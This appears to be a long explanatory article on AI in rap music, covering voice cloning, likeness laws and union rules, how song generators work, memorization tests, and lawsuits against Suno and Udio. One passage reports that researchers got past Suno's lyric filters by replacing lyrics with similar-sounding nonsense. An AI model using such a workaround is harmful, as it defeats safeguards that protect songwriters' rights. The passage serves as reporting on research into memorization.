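The hard part is separating the producer's timbre from the words. If some of it stays mixed in, the finished verse will sound partly like him, which *DAFMSVC* (2025) calls timbre leakage. The system in *YingMusic-SVC* (2025) reduces this by first converting the recording into a different, randomly chosen voice, so that the next component is trained to work independently of the singer's voice. It also adjusts the target's timbre to the pitch, because a real singer sounds brighter on high notes and has more chest resonance on low ones.

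Some newer systems, including the one in *DAFMSVC*, can imitate a singer whose voice was not in their training data. Someone copying a famous rapper may therefore not need to train a model for him.

The producer still has to write and perform the verse. The clone keeps his timing, so if he raps stiffly, Cube's cloned voice will too. Cube's complaint on the podcast about people who skip the work therefore applies less to a voice clone than to a song generated from a prompt, but his older complaint about payment applies directly to voice clones.

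### Cube's sample and Dre's sample

Cube made that complaint on the Full Send podcast in May 2023, a month after "Heart on My Sleeve" came out. In the same interview, he called AI "demonic" and said Drake should sue whoever had made the song. He threatened to sue anyone who copied his own voice, as well as "the people and the platform" that played the copy. The Fader takes "the people" to include ordinary listeners, though Cube may have meant only DJs and broadcasters. He then compared a copied voice to a sample. XXL quotes him as saying, "Somebody can't take your original voice and manipulate it without having to pay."

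Cube had compared AI with sampling to argue that people who copy must pay. Three years later, Dre made the same comparison to argue that musicians should be free to try a new method. The two arguments are compatible, since Dre made something new in "Nuthin' but a 'G' Thang" and Leon Haywood still got his share.

Cube's comparison was inexact as a description of the law in 2023, because a voice clone need not contain any part of his records. Legislators have since treated voices separately from samples, in a way that favours performers. The newer laws generally let Cube decide who can clone his voice, whereas the decision to allow sampling of an old Ice Cube record belongs to its owners, who may not include him.

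### Laws on copied voices

Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024), known as the ELVIS Act, has been in force since 1 July 2024. It makes a person's voice their property and defines "voice" to include a simulation that listeners can readily identify as that person's. The definition does not mention AI, so it could arguably also cover an imitation by a skilled human impressionist.

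The act covers most of the people Cube threatened to sue. He could sue someone who publishes or performs a copy of his voice knowing he had not authorised it, and a platform that knowingly makes the copy available. If he had an exclusive contract with a record company, it could sue too.

He could also sue the supplier of a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice. This probably covers a program sold as an Ice Cube voice, but not general software that can convert any singer's voice into any other's. There are exceptions for news, criticism, satire and parody. Someone who only listened to the song at home would face little legal risk.

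Congress has not yet passed a national law. Eight senators from each party introduced the current bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), on 20 May. It would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. A living adult could license that right for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses. A film made under the licence could stay in circulation after the licence expired.

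The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). It still had not become law on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, was urging Congress to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The version the senators introduced would leave older state laws on digital replicas in place, including Tennessee's.

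In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real harms to privacy. The worry is reasonable because, although the bill exempts parody, a website can protect itself from lawsuits by promptly removing whatever a rights holder complains about. A company that gets thousands of complaints may not spend long checking whether a fake Ice Cube verse is parody.

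These laws protect a voice or a face but, like copyright, they do not protect a production style, so Dre would have no claim under them against the imitator in Cube's other question.

### Dre's film under the union contract

Dre imagined a deal in which a producer pays Cube for a replica that he approves. Hollywood's most detailed rules for such deals are in the contract between the studios and SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union. The union first won terms on digital replicas in 2023, after a months-long strike. The current contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and more than 91 percent of voting members approved it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

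The rules depend partly on where the replica came from. The contract treats a replica as employment-based if a studio makes it in connection with an actor's work on a film, perhaps from a scan of his body. An independently created replica is made without that connection and appears in a film on which the actor did not otherwise work. The replica used for Cube's role would normally be independently created, unless the producer reused one from his earlier films.

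In either case, the producer must get the actor's consent first. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, the producer has to give the actor a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" and cannot get consent for all future projects at once. An independently created replica does not require consent where the First Amendment protects the use, as it may in a satire or a biographical film.

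Before 2026, the producer of Cube's film would have had to negotiate a fee, but the contract set no minimum. The minimum is now the union's rate for a day's acting, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The actor also receives residuals, which are payments for later showings of a film, if performing in person would have earned them.

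A day's pay is not much for a leading role. A producer who uses an employment-based replica in the film it was made for generally has to estimate how many days the actor would have worked and pay for those days. The agents' summary includes no such calculation for an independently created replica, so an actor whose copy appears in every scene may have to bargain for anything above the minimum.

Dre's example gives the actor more control over approval than the contract does. Under the contract, the actor agrees to a described use before the producer creates the performance, and the producer has to ask again if his plans change. But neither the union's guide nor the agents' summary lists a right to approve the result. A description such as "the character quarrels with his brother in a car" does not specify how the character looks or speaks, or ensure that the acting is good. An actor who wants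 the right to reject a bad performance by his replica has to negotiate for it.

California has a separate law on such contracts, *Labor Code section 927*, which also covers performers outside the union. It makes a clause about a digital replica unenforceable if the clause lets the replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose contract covers replicas.

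Because its conditions must be met together, the section does not help an actor without a lawyer who sells his replica for a hundred dollars if the contract describes the uses properly. The legislature addressed vague contracts but let the parties set the price.

| Rules | Consent | Description of the use | Minimum pay | Approval of the finished performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA contract | For each project, with limited exceptions | Required | One day's acting rate for an independently created replica | By negotiation |
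| California's Labor Code | Through the performer's contract | Usually required if he has no lawyer or union | None | By negotiation |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Required, with exceptions | Not required | None | By negotiation |
| NO FAKES Act (not in force) | In writing, for up to ten years | Required, unless a union contract covers replicas | None | By negotiation |

### A star and an unknown

Cube is famous enough to get everything in Dre's example, including a veto over the finished scenes. He could even own the replica and license it to the producer, an option that SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) mentions.

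A studio can make a scan a condition of hiring an actor, even an unknown one being offered her first decent television part. The producer must normally give her 48 hours' notice and get her separate signature, but may hire somebody else if she refuses. When members ask about this, SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) begins its reply, "The short answer is yes." It adds that producers made scans a condition of employment even before 2023, though less openly.

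Since July 2026 a producer has needed an "articulable business reason" to ask a performer for a scan, but he does not have to volunteer it. The studio will own the replica, but it must ask her again before using it in another project. She has more control over those later uses than she had over the first scan, which she was asked for when she badly needed the job.

She may also earn nothing extra from the replica. *Digital Replicas 101* gives the example of an actor with a major role in a one-hour show who works for three days while her replica does the equivalent of three more. If her original fee would have covered all six days, the producer owes her no more. She loses no money, but she spends three fewer days on set, where an inexperienced actor learns the job and meets people who might hire her again. Cube raised a similar worry about practice in music.

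Synthetic performers may be a bigger threat to a little-known actor than replicas of her. These are AI-generated characters that do not depict any recognisable actor. A producer pays for Cube's face because audiences know it, but if he only needs a plausible stranger, he could use a synthetic performer instead. Tilly Norwood, one such character, alarmed many actors in 2025.

The union had expected to propose that producers pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, but the studios would not accept this. They agreed instead not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract does not define the phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty will deter studios, because an arbitrator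 could award damages larger than an actor's fee. That may work for a while, but a fixed price would protect actors more securely.

Actors who cannot refuse digital scanning individually can sometimes do so as a group. In December 2025 members of Equity, the British actors' union, voted overwhelmingly to refuse scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The ballot was indicative, meaning it tested support for industrial action without starting any. In America, the 2026 contract bars studios from using replicas to replace striking actors.

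### Tupac Shakur at Coachella

Dre has been involved with something like a digital replica before. When he and Snoop Dogg headlined the Coachella music festival in California in April 2012, a lifelike image of Tupac Shakur, who died in 1996, appeared during their set. Shakur had recorded "California Love" with Dre. Press accounts at the time credited Dre with the idea for the appearance.

The Shakur figure at Coachella, still often called a hologram, was computer animation reflected off a transparent screen, and it predated the AI systems that Dre and Cube were discussing. It was more than old concert footage, because it greeted Coachella by name and the first festival took place three years after Shakur's death.

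Shakur's mother, Afeni Shakur, reportedly gave her permission, which was the closest anyone could get to his consent. A relative can protect a dead performer's reputation and income but can only guess whether he would have liked the show. In Dre's later example, the performer is alive to approve what the producer does.

Under current rules, the family can give permission in a dead performer's place. The SAG-AFTRA contract generally requires producers to ask the estate or, failing that, the union before using a replica of a dead actor. California passed a second law in 2024 that expanded its restrictions on replicas of dead performers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

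Under the NO FAKES Act, the right to control digital replicas of a person would last for ten years after their death, and heirs who kept using it could renew it for up to seventy years after the death. In the committee's version, the heirs of someone who died long ago could still register the right if they showed recent authorised use. Shakur's estate could probably qualify because his records are still on sale, and its right could then last until 2066.

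Musicians disagree about copying dead artists, even when their families might agree. In 2023 the producer Timbaland planned to legitimise AI-generated music featuring dead artists. The engineer Young Guru told him publicly that this was "dangerous at a basic level" and "corny", objections that paying the artist's estate would not address.

### Whether Cube objects to paid copies

In the published accounts of the podcast, Cube does not reject Dre's film example. In MusicRadar's account, he responded by asking about an imitator of Dre's style, and his other reported objections all concerned how people make music.

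His remarks from 2023 do not settle the matter either. He demanded payment, but he also said he did not want to hear an AI Drake song and complained that AI was making music sound artificial. A listener could dislike an AI performance for that reason even if Drake had approved it.

Cube has apparently softened since then, according to Generations' *Dr. Dre enthousiaste pour l'IA dans la musique et le cinéma*. He and Dre may therefore not disagree about a copy that the performer has approved and been paid for. Cube might well turn down the role, but Dre's example allows for that because the producer has to ask him first.

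## 2024 to 2026: how song generators work and whether that is like sampling

Whether Dre's comparison of AI with sampling holds depends partly on what a song generator does with the recordings it learned from. Suno and Udio, the two leading companies, publish little about this. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compares 105 music systems and reports that developers named no specific source of training data for 43 of them, including both companies' products.

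Several research groups explain how their generators work and let anyone run them. One of these generators, HeartMuLa, came out in January 2026 and turns lyrics and a short description into a song of up to six minutes.

### Turning a recording into codes

A digital recording is a list of numbers that measure a sound wave at closely spaced moments. At 32,000 measurements a second, a three-minute song in mono takes 5.76 million numbers. Predicting them one after another would be slow, and a single number carries almost no information about the music. Most generators therefore use a codec, a pair of programs that convert sound into a much shorter list of codes and back again.

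The codec of MusicGen, an open model from 2023, divides each second into 50 frames and describes each frame with four codes. Three minutes of music become 180 × 50 × 4 = 36,000 codes, 160 times fewer numbers than before encoding. Each code is the number of an entry in a table of 2,048 patterns. The first code identifies the pattern closest to the frame, the second identifies the one closest to what the first left out, and the other two correct what remains. Modrzejewski and colleagues compare the result to a sketch followed by finer and finer corrections.

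HeartMuLa's codec, described in *HeartMuLa* (2026), compresses the music further. Three minutes of stereo sound, at 48,000 measurements a second per channel, take 17.28 million numbers. The codec reduces these to 18,000 codes, using 12.5 frames a second and eight codes per frame, each from a table of 8,192 entries. The codes would fit into about 29 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the uncompressed recording. This much compression loses detail, which the program that rebuilds the sound has to fill in.

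### Predicting the song

HeartMuLa generates a song much as a chatbot generates a sentence, choosing each item based on the ones before it. In training, the model received the codes of a real song up to some point and predicted the next one. The training program then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct code more likely next time. The main stage of training went through 100,000 hours of music five times.

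To make a new song, the user supplies lyrics with the verse and chorus marked, and can add tags for the genre, mood or instruments. The user can also supply a ten-second recording to steer the style. The software reduces the recording to numbers that describe the music but not the singer's timbre, because the developers did not want to release a model that could copy voices. It places the lyrics, tags and numbers before the first frame of the song, so that they influence every prediction.

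A large network predicts each frame's first code, which carries the rough musical content, and a smaller network adds the other seven. The model gives every possible code a probability. In the developers' tests, the software then drew one at random from the fifty most likely, so the same request can produce a different song each time. A decoder then adjusts random noise in ten steps to fit the codes, and another program calculates the sound wave.

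Other generators use noise in this way to compose the song itself. One is ACE-Step 1.5, which Gong, Song and colleagues released for anyone to use (*ACE-Step 1.5*, 2026). A language model first expands the request into a plan with a tempo, a key and a structure. A second model then starts with noise for the entire song and removes it in about eight steps. This takes about a second for a four-minute song on a data-centre chip.

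Neither model needs to look up an old record while it generates a song, because what it learned is stored in its parameters. HeartMuLa has about 3.3 billion parameters, which take up 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 100,000 hours of training music would take up about 58 gigabytes even as codes. The model is almost certainly too small to hold copies of all that music, but it has plenty of room for copies of some songs.

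### Prompts, uploads and stems

Users have the least control when they only write a prompt. They can ask for a slow West Coast beat with a high synthesizer, but they can't choose the synthesizer's notes. Users who write their own lyrics contribute more, and in rap the lyrics may be most of the song.

ACE-Step can rework an uploaded recording. To make what Gong and colleagues call a cover, it reduces the recording to five codes a second, which preserve the melody and rhythm, and generates new sound to fit them. It can also replace one passage and leave the rest alone, add an instrument, or build an arrangement around a single part. A producer who uploads his own beat has already chosen its tempo, chords and groove.

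Dre's remark that he uses AI to see what it would do with something he has just made sounds most like this. But he has not said which programs he uses, and his description could cover anything from generating whole tracks to separating stems, according to The Next Web's *Dr Dre says only people who struggle to create are scared*.

Stem separation splits a finished recording into parts such as drums, bass and voice. The user still has to decide what to do with them. Stem separation removes one of the old reasons for replaying a record, because a producer who wanted only the bass from Leon Haywood's song could now extract it. He would still be using a piece of Haywood's record, so this is sampling with a better tool and requires the same permissions.

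### Whether generators reproduce songs

A generator can reproduce a song from its training data even though it doesn't keep a library of recordings. Researchers call this memorization, and they disagree about how common it is.

The developers of YuE, another open generator, tested their own model by giving it 30-second clips and the original lyrics of songs from its training data. They compared 1,200 results with 1,200 training songs, using software that recognises different versions of the same melody. *YuE* (2025) reports that the results were much less similar to the training songs than real cover versions are to their originals. Short drum loops sometimes recurred, but the developers found no extensive copying.

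Other researchers later got YuE to replicate songs by giving it the songs' exact lyrics. Suno has filters against such requests, but the same researchers got around them by replacing the lyrics with similar-sounding nonsense. For example, they changed "Mom's spaghetti", from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", to "Bob's confetti". *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results and adds a larger test.

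Vohra and colleagues gave the song generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs and no other description. They then used version-matching software to compare each generated song with all 2,000 original recordings. The correct original was among the ten closest matches for 5.5 percent of the songs, compared with 0.5 percent expected by chance. With the generator's planning model switched off, the figure fell to 2.2 percent. The developers have not published a list of their training songs, so the researchers could not confirm that the model had learned from these recordings, though it probably had learned from many of them.

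The German collecting society GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, ran a similar test on Suno for a lawsuit. It entered the lyrics, title and style of well-known songs but gave no instructions about melody or harmony. A Munich court found original elements of six songs in the output and ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*.

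All these tests supplied the original lyrics, which makes a match much more likely. They show that generators can copy songs, but not how often this happens to people who write their own lyrics. The risk for those people is probably small, but it is awkward because, unlike a producer who samples a record, they may not know which song the software has copied.

### Compared with sampling

| | Sampling a record | Generating from a prompt | Reworking one's own recording |
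|---|---|---|---|
| Can people identify the source? | Usually | Rarely, unless the model reproduces a known song | The upload, yes; the training data, rarely |
| Does the result contain copied sound? | Yes | Normally not, though it may reproduce a song | It may keep parts of the upload |
| What does the person choose? | The record, the passage and what to build around it | The request, perhaps the lyrics, and which result to keep | The original music, the request and what to keep |
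| Who must give permission? | The owners of the composition and the master | The owners of any song it reproduces; for training, American law is unsettled | The same as for a prompt |
| Who gets paid? | Both sets of owners, on negotiated terms | Rights holders who have a deal with the generator's company | The same as for a prompt |

Who gets paid depends on whether people can identify the source. Haywood received a share of "'G' Thang" because everyone could tell the groove was his. If a generator produces a similar groove after learning from millions of recordings, nobody can say with confidence how much of it came from Haywood.

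Some researchers are trying to keep better records. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes a generator that makes single stems from other recordings and logs whose music it used. The researchers checked the log by searching the training data for music that the generator had reproduced, and found only one case in which the log omitted the rights holders. This is encouraging for paying rights holders, but the method tracks the recordings supplied for each new stem. It does not measure how much every recording in the training data contributed, which is the harder problem for a generator like Suno.

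A generated song is more like Dre's replays than his samples, because it is new sound based on old music. But Dre knew which song he was replaying, and its writer got a credit, whereas someone who types a prompt usually has no particular song to credit.

Cube's objection is strongest when it concerns choice, at least against people who only write prompts. Dre's comparison is reasonable if he means that sampling and AI both make new music out of old recordings, but if he means that a person does the same work in both cases, it is true only of some ways of using AI.

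### The American lawsuits over training data

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio for using their recordings as training data without permission. The complaint against Suno covered 560 works. Suno admitted that building its service had required tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" the labels' own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Suno's main defence is fair use.

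The labels later searched Suno's training data with software that recognises recordings by their sound, and tried to add about 61,000 recordings to the case. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the judge thought the recordings belonged in a parallel case. Universal and Sony filed that second case in September 2026, covering 60,202 recordings. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company infringes wilfully, so the maximum is just over $9 billion. The award could be far smaller, and Suno may win.

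The new suit also concerns v6, the model Suno released that month in partnership with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe. Suno says v6 learned from licensed music and from its users' "interactions", including their creations. Universal and Sony take "interactions" to mean songs that Suno's older models generated, according to Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. If they are right, v6 could have learned indirectly from their recordings without Suno copying those recordings again. No court has decided whether that would infringe their rights.

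Suno also admits that it used a downloading program to take training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). The labels and a group of independent artists argue that Suno got around YouTube's protections against downloading, which could be illegal even if the training was fair use. Moreno's *Suno Loses Bid To Dismiss Artists' AI Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in Massachusetts let the artists proceed with that claim and with a claim that Suno created unauthorised derivative works, meaning new works based on theirs. The judge has not decided whether either claim is true.

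Round Hill Music, an independent publisher, sued Suno the same month. It also sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Bright Data, which collects material from websites. Eslinger (2026), in *PE Music Rights Co. Sues Anthropic, Suno Over AI Training*, says the dispute is over songs and lyrics. But Your EDM's *Round Hill Music Takes Anthropic and Suno to Court Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the Suno complaint concerns master recordings, including Bonnie Tyler's "Total Eclipse of the Heart". Since Round Hill is a publisher, it is more likely to be suing over the compositions. It may expand the two cases to more than 10,000 works and says it intends to go to trial.

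By early December 2026, no American court had decided whether training a song generator is fair use. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until the judge in the first had ruled on that question, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

American judges have reached different conclusions about other kinds of AI, as The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) explains. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but he did not excuse its downloads from pirate websites. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it lacked meaningful evidence of market harm, but he said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's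 case summaries. The court noted that the tool could not generate new text, so the decision does not settle the question for generators.

Both sides can use these rulings. Alsup's supports Suno's argument that training is different from copying for its own sake. But Suno's downloads from YouTube could count against the company, and a generated song competes with human songs more directly than a search tool competes with a novel. The US Copyright Office leaned towards the rights holders in a 2025 report on training. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues' summary, it considered large-scale commercial copying to make competing works, especially after illegal access, to be beyond the established limits of fair use. The report does not bind the courts.

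Judges' findings on market harm are hard to predict. At an October 2026 hearing over Anthropic's use of song lyrics, Judge Eumi Lee questioned the music publishers' claim that Claude's lyrics threaten the market for theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. She did not rule that day.

### The German ruling

GEMA won most of its case against Suno on 31 July 2026. The Munich Regional Court found that Suno had infringed the copyright in six compositions, including "Rasputin", which Boney M. made famous. The case concerned the compositions, not the recordings, so Suno could not win by showing that its software had made new sounds.

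The German court treated the training, the model and the songs it generated as separate infringements. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared Suno's model to an MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains the song. The comparison fits songs that the model recognisably reproduces when given their lyrics, but it is much weaker for the many training songs that nobody has managed to extract. A British court took the opposite view in a case over an image generator.

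Suno argued that users were responsible for what they requested. The court disagreed because the prompts were simple and Suno had chosen the training data and built the model. It also applied American law to the copies Suno had made in the United States and rejected fair use. The Decoder reports that the court distinguished Suno from Anthropic and Meta because those companies' models had not given users the original works to any substantial extent.

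An American judge doesn't have to follow a German court's reading of American law. Suno can also appeal, and it said the court had misunderstood its technology and the law, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. For now, the decision gives more support to paying songwriters whose work a generator has memorized than to paying those whose work it has only learned from.

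### Licences and who gets the money

Many of the companies that sued have since made deals. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November. Udio then signed licences with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. In June 2026 Udio reached an agreement with the National Music Publishers' Association, whose president, David Israelite, said the deal was the first to value songs and recordings equally in AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

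Sony is the only major label without a Udio deal. It sued Udio again in July after a judge in New York refused to let it add 30,442 recordings to its existing case (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*).

These deals weaken the argument that a company could never license enough music to build a song generator. They also bring AI closer to sampling after the Biz Markie case, when record companies began to clear samples in advance. But unlike a sample licence, which covers one use of one record, a training licence can cover a whole catalogue, so the companies need a rule for dividing the money among thousands of people.

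A licence with a label also doesn't guarantee that the musicians on its records are paid. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union that picketed Don Lewis in 1984, sued companies belonging to Universal and Warner. It alleges that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying the union or paying the musicians as their contract required. No court has ruled on this. If the union wins, some session players could earn more from AI than they did from sampling, which normally paid them nothing.

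### Who is the author of a prompted song

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not make a person the author of the result. A prompt conveys an idea of what the user wants, but the software determines how to express it. In the Office's view, rewriting the prompt many times does not change this, because the user is only generating more unpredictable results and choosing among them.

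People can still own what they contribute. Someone who writes a rap and has a generator perform it owns the words. A producer who uploads his own beat keeps his rights in that part of the result if the beat remains recognisable. He can also own a creative arrangement of generated passages or the changes he makes to them. Dre would probably own plenty of what he makes with AI, based on what he has described of his way of working.

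Someone who made a song by typing one sentence would own little or none of its copyright, even if it became a hit. Other producers could then sample its generated parts without permission, as long as those parts didn't reproduce an older song.

The courts may still disagree with the Copyright Office. Jason Allen, who made a picture with an image generator, is suing the Office for refusing to register his copyright. By late November 2026, both sides had asked for a decision without a trial (Myers, 2026, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*).

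The Copyright Office's view of prompts is close to Cube's, since both think the person writing the prompt leaves the important decisions to the software. But the Office was deciding who can own a work, and copyright does not require years of practice, so a beginner who hums a tune into his phone is the tune's author.

### Copying Dre's style

Dre could not use copyright to stop the producer in Cube's question from imitating his style. *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles* (Adlin, 2026) reports that Suno relied on the same principle on 3 November 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a proposed class action over the copying of musicians' identifying attributes.

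Training raises a separate question because a company that trains a generator first makes copies of the recordings, whereas a producer who imitated Dre in 1993 learned by listening to his records, which does not copy them. If Suno copied Dre's records, their owners may have a claim against the company even when a track later generated in his style infringes nothing.

The producer could also do the copying himself. Gong and colleagues designed ACE-Step so that users can adapt it to their own style with just a few songs, but the method doesn't require those songs to be their own. If the producer adapted it with *The Chronic*, he would have to defend his own copying of the album.

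Some imitation may happen without anyone requesting it. Vohra and colleagues removed the artists' names from their 2,000 sets of lyrics, but a simple classifier could still identify the right artist from ACE-Step's internal numbers 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing among the 100 artists. On the finished audio, the best result was 11 percent, compared with 45 percent on the original recordings. A fairly faint trace of the artist therefore seems to reach the sound, though a classifier's success does not show that a listener would notice it.

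Through the licences, music companies are beginning to charge for the use of styles, even though copyright does not protect style. Israelite described Udio as a platform on which people can "reimagine music using the distinct styles of songwriters and artists". The companies can charge for this because they control the recordings and songs from which a generator learns the styles.

Dre asked the imitator for nothing, but under a licence of this kind the owners of his music could still be paid. Some of that money might go to Universal and the investment firm Shamrock, which paid more than $200 million for the music income and assets he sold in 2023, according to The Next Web.

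## Summer 2026: which rap artists took up AI and which refused

Dre told Cube that people angry about AI are not very creative, and that men their age resist it because they don't want to learn a new technology. By then, well-known rap artists had been arguing about AI in public for more than a year, so both claims can be tested against plenty of them.

Much of the use of AI in music is not public. Harvey Mason Jr., a songwriter and producer who heads the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, has described pop and R&B sessions in which people used AI to fill out drum loops, extend verses and choruses, or generate entire tracks. Alex Suskind, news director of the music magazine Pitchfork, summarised his interviews in Interlochen Public Radio's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026).

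The Fader's *Tyga and Fenix Flexin are not beating the AI allegations* (2026) reports that an anonymous producer is suing Ye, formerly Kanye West, for $220,000 over unpaid work on two albums, *Vultures 2* and *Bully*. He says the work included building more than 13 AI voice models, generating over 400 vocals and recording his own voice. The A.V. Club's *Kanye West claims forthcoming album will feature “NO AI”* reported that Ye had promised *Bully* would contain no AI.

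### Timbaland's virtual artist

Timbaland, who produced Nelly Furtado's "Promiscuous", is rap's most open supporter of AI. In June 2025 he announced Stage Zero, an AI entertainment company he founded with his creative partner Zayd Portillo and the film producer Rocky Mudaliar. Its first act was TaTa, an AI-generated singer. Rolling Stone India's *Timbaland’s New Artist Is Young, Photogenic — and Not Human* (2025) reports that he had wanted to do this since he began using Suno the year before. He also advises Suno, so he has a business interest in its success.

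MusicRadar explains that Timbaland and Portillo produce demos of TaTa's songs and give them to Suno to develop. The company called TaTa "a living, learning, autonomous music artist", but "autonomous" looks like marketing, because two experienced musicians make many of the decisions before the software starts. The method resembles what Dre says he does with his own music, except that Timbaland releases the songs under the name of an invented person. It isn't clear how much of the demos remains in the finished songs.

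Timbaland was open about using AI but still drew criticism. Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, had already attacked his 2023 plan for music featuring dead artists. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) quotes Guru's later Instagram plea to him that human expression "can never be reduced to this". Guru also said he had students who worshipped Timbaland and would take his example as permission to do the same.

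According to VICE, Timbaland has said that he understands the fear of AI and that it probably affects him more than anyone because music is his life's work, but he will adapt. This is a reasonable answer to people who are afraid of losing work, but it does not address Guru's worry about the students, who have not yet had a career that could teach them what Timbaland knows.

### "Rubberz"

Fenix Flexin, of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia, was known for rough West Coast rap, but in June 2026 he released "Rubberz," a 1980s-style synth-pop song sung in a British accent. When a listener accused him of using AI, he replied, "No sirrrrrrr, recorded same as all music I do." He said the only differences were reverb, a fake accent and Auto-Tune, which corrects or deliberately distorts a singer's pitch. XXL's *Fenix Flexin Insists He Never Denied Using AI to Create ‘Rubberz’* gives the exchange.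 The credited producer, Purps on the Beat, also denied the accusation.

On 30 July another producer, Medasin, posted a video arguing that the song came from Treblo, a song generator formerly called Sonauto. HotNewHipHop's *Fenix Flexin's "RUBBERZ" Allegedly Exposed As AI-Generated* describes his evidence. A snippet that Fenix had posted before the release had "Sonauto" in its file name. Medasin also typed a vague request into Treblo and got a voice much like the one on the record. He said the program kept generating lyrics from "Rubberz", including plastic smiles and snapping rubber bands.

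The program might have learned those lyrics from the hit, so Medasin replaced Fenix's name in the request with Eminem's and got the same words. The check was sensible but inconclusive, and it is weaker evidence than the file name, because a model that had learned from the song could reproduce its lyrics under any name.

Treblo then released a detector, which found that the company's software had "very likely" made the track. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* reports the company's claim that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one track in 10,000. If that is accurate, Treblo's software was almost certainly used, but the error rate does not show how much of the song it made. Treblo also stood to gain from being linked to a hit.

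On 7 August Fenix wrote that he had never denied using AI and had only said it had nothing to do with the recording process. This is hard to reconcile with his answer in June. He added that he hadn't known what the app was until the song was mixed, and that people should keep up with the times "or get left behind". Dre gave Cube nearly the same advice three months later.

Complex and The Fader both call "Rubberz" the first fully AI-generated song to reach the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, where it peaked at number 58. Fenix admitted to using AI, but not to generating the whole song with it. He has not said who ran the software, whether it wrote the words and melody, or how much of the voice is his.

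Complex's *26 Rappers on What They Think of AI in Music* reports that during the argument he had shown his session in Pro Tools, a recording program, as proof that he made the song normally. That proves little, since a producer can import generated audio into a session like any other file. He may also have a financial reason to be vague, because under the Copyright Office's view of prompts, nobody would own much of a song that Treblo generated entirely.

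### Tyga's *$tarface*

Tyga, another West Coast rapper, released the 1980s-style album *$tarface* on 31 July. He too denied using AI at first. AfroTech reports that he admitted it in an interview with Vibe on 6 August, saying he and his collaborators had used it as a tool. He said AI had supplied some of the synthesizers and a guitar solo, but maintained that he had written the album and recorded all the vocals himself.

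By that account, *$tarface* is AI-assisted rather than fully generated. Tyga compared the criticism to the early hostility to Auto-Tune, but Auto-Tune alters what a singer has already sung, while a generated solo replaces a guitarist. The drum machine would have been a better comparison, although it would also have reminded people of the session drummers it replaced.

Suskind said little was known about how Tyga had used AI. Tyga saw no reason to say more and compared doing so to a magician explaining his tricks. He has not named the software or said how many songs it contributed to, and it is unclear whether a person or the AI wrote the notes of the synthesizer parts.

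mxdwn reports that the singer and rapper Doja Cat insulted him for making an AI album. Pitchfork gave the album 0.0, its first such score for a new album by a single artist since 2006. Suskind, who does not work on reviews, thought the score was partly a judgement of the music and partly a statement about what the album represents. The score is therefore poor evidence of how good AI-assisted music can sound, but it helps explain why an artist might keep quiet.

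### The August interview

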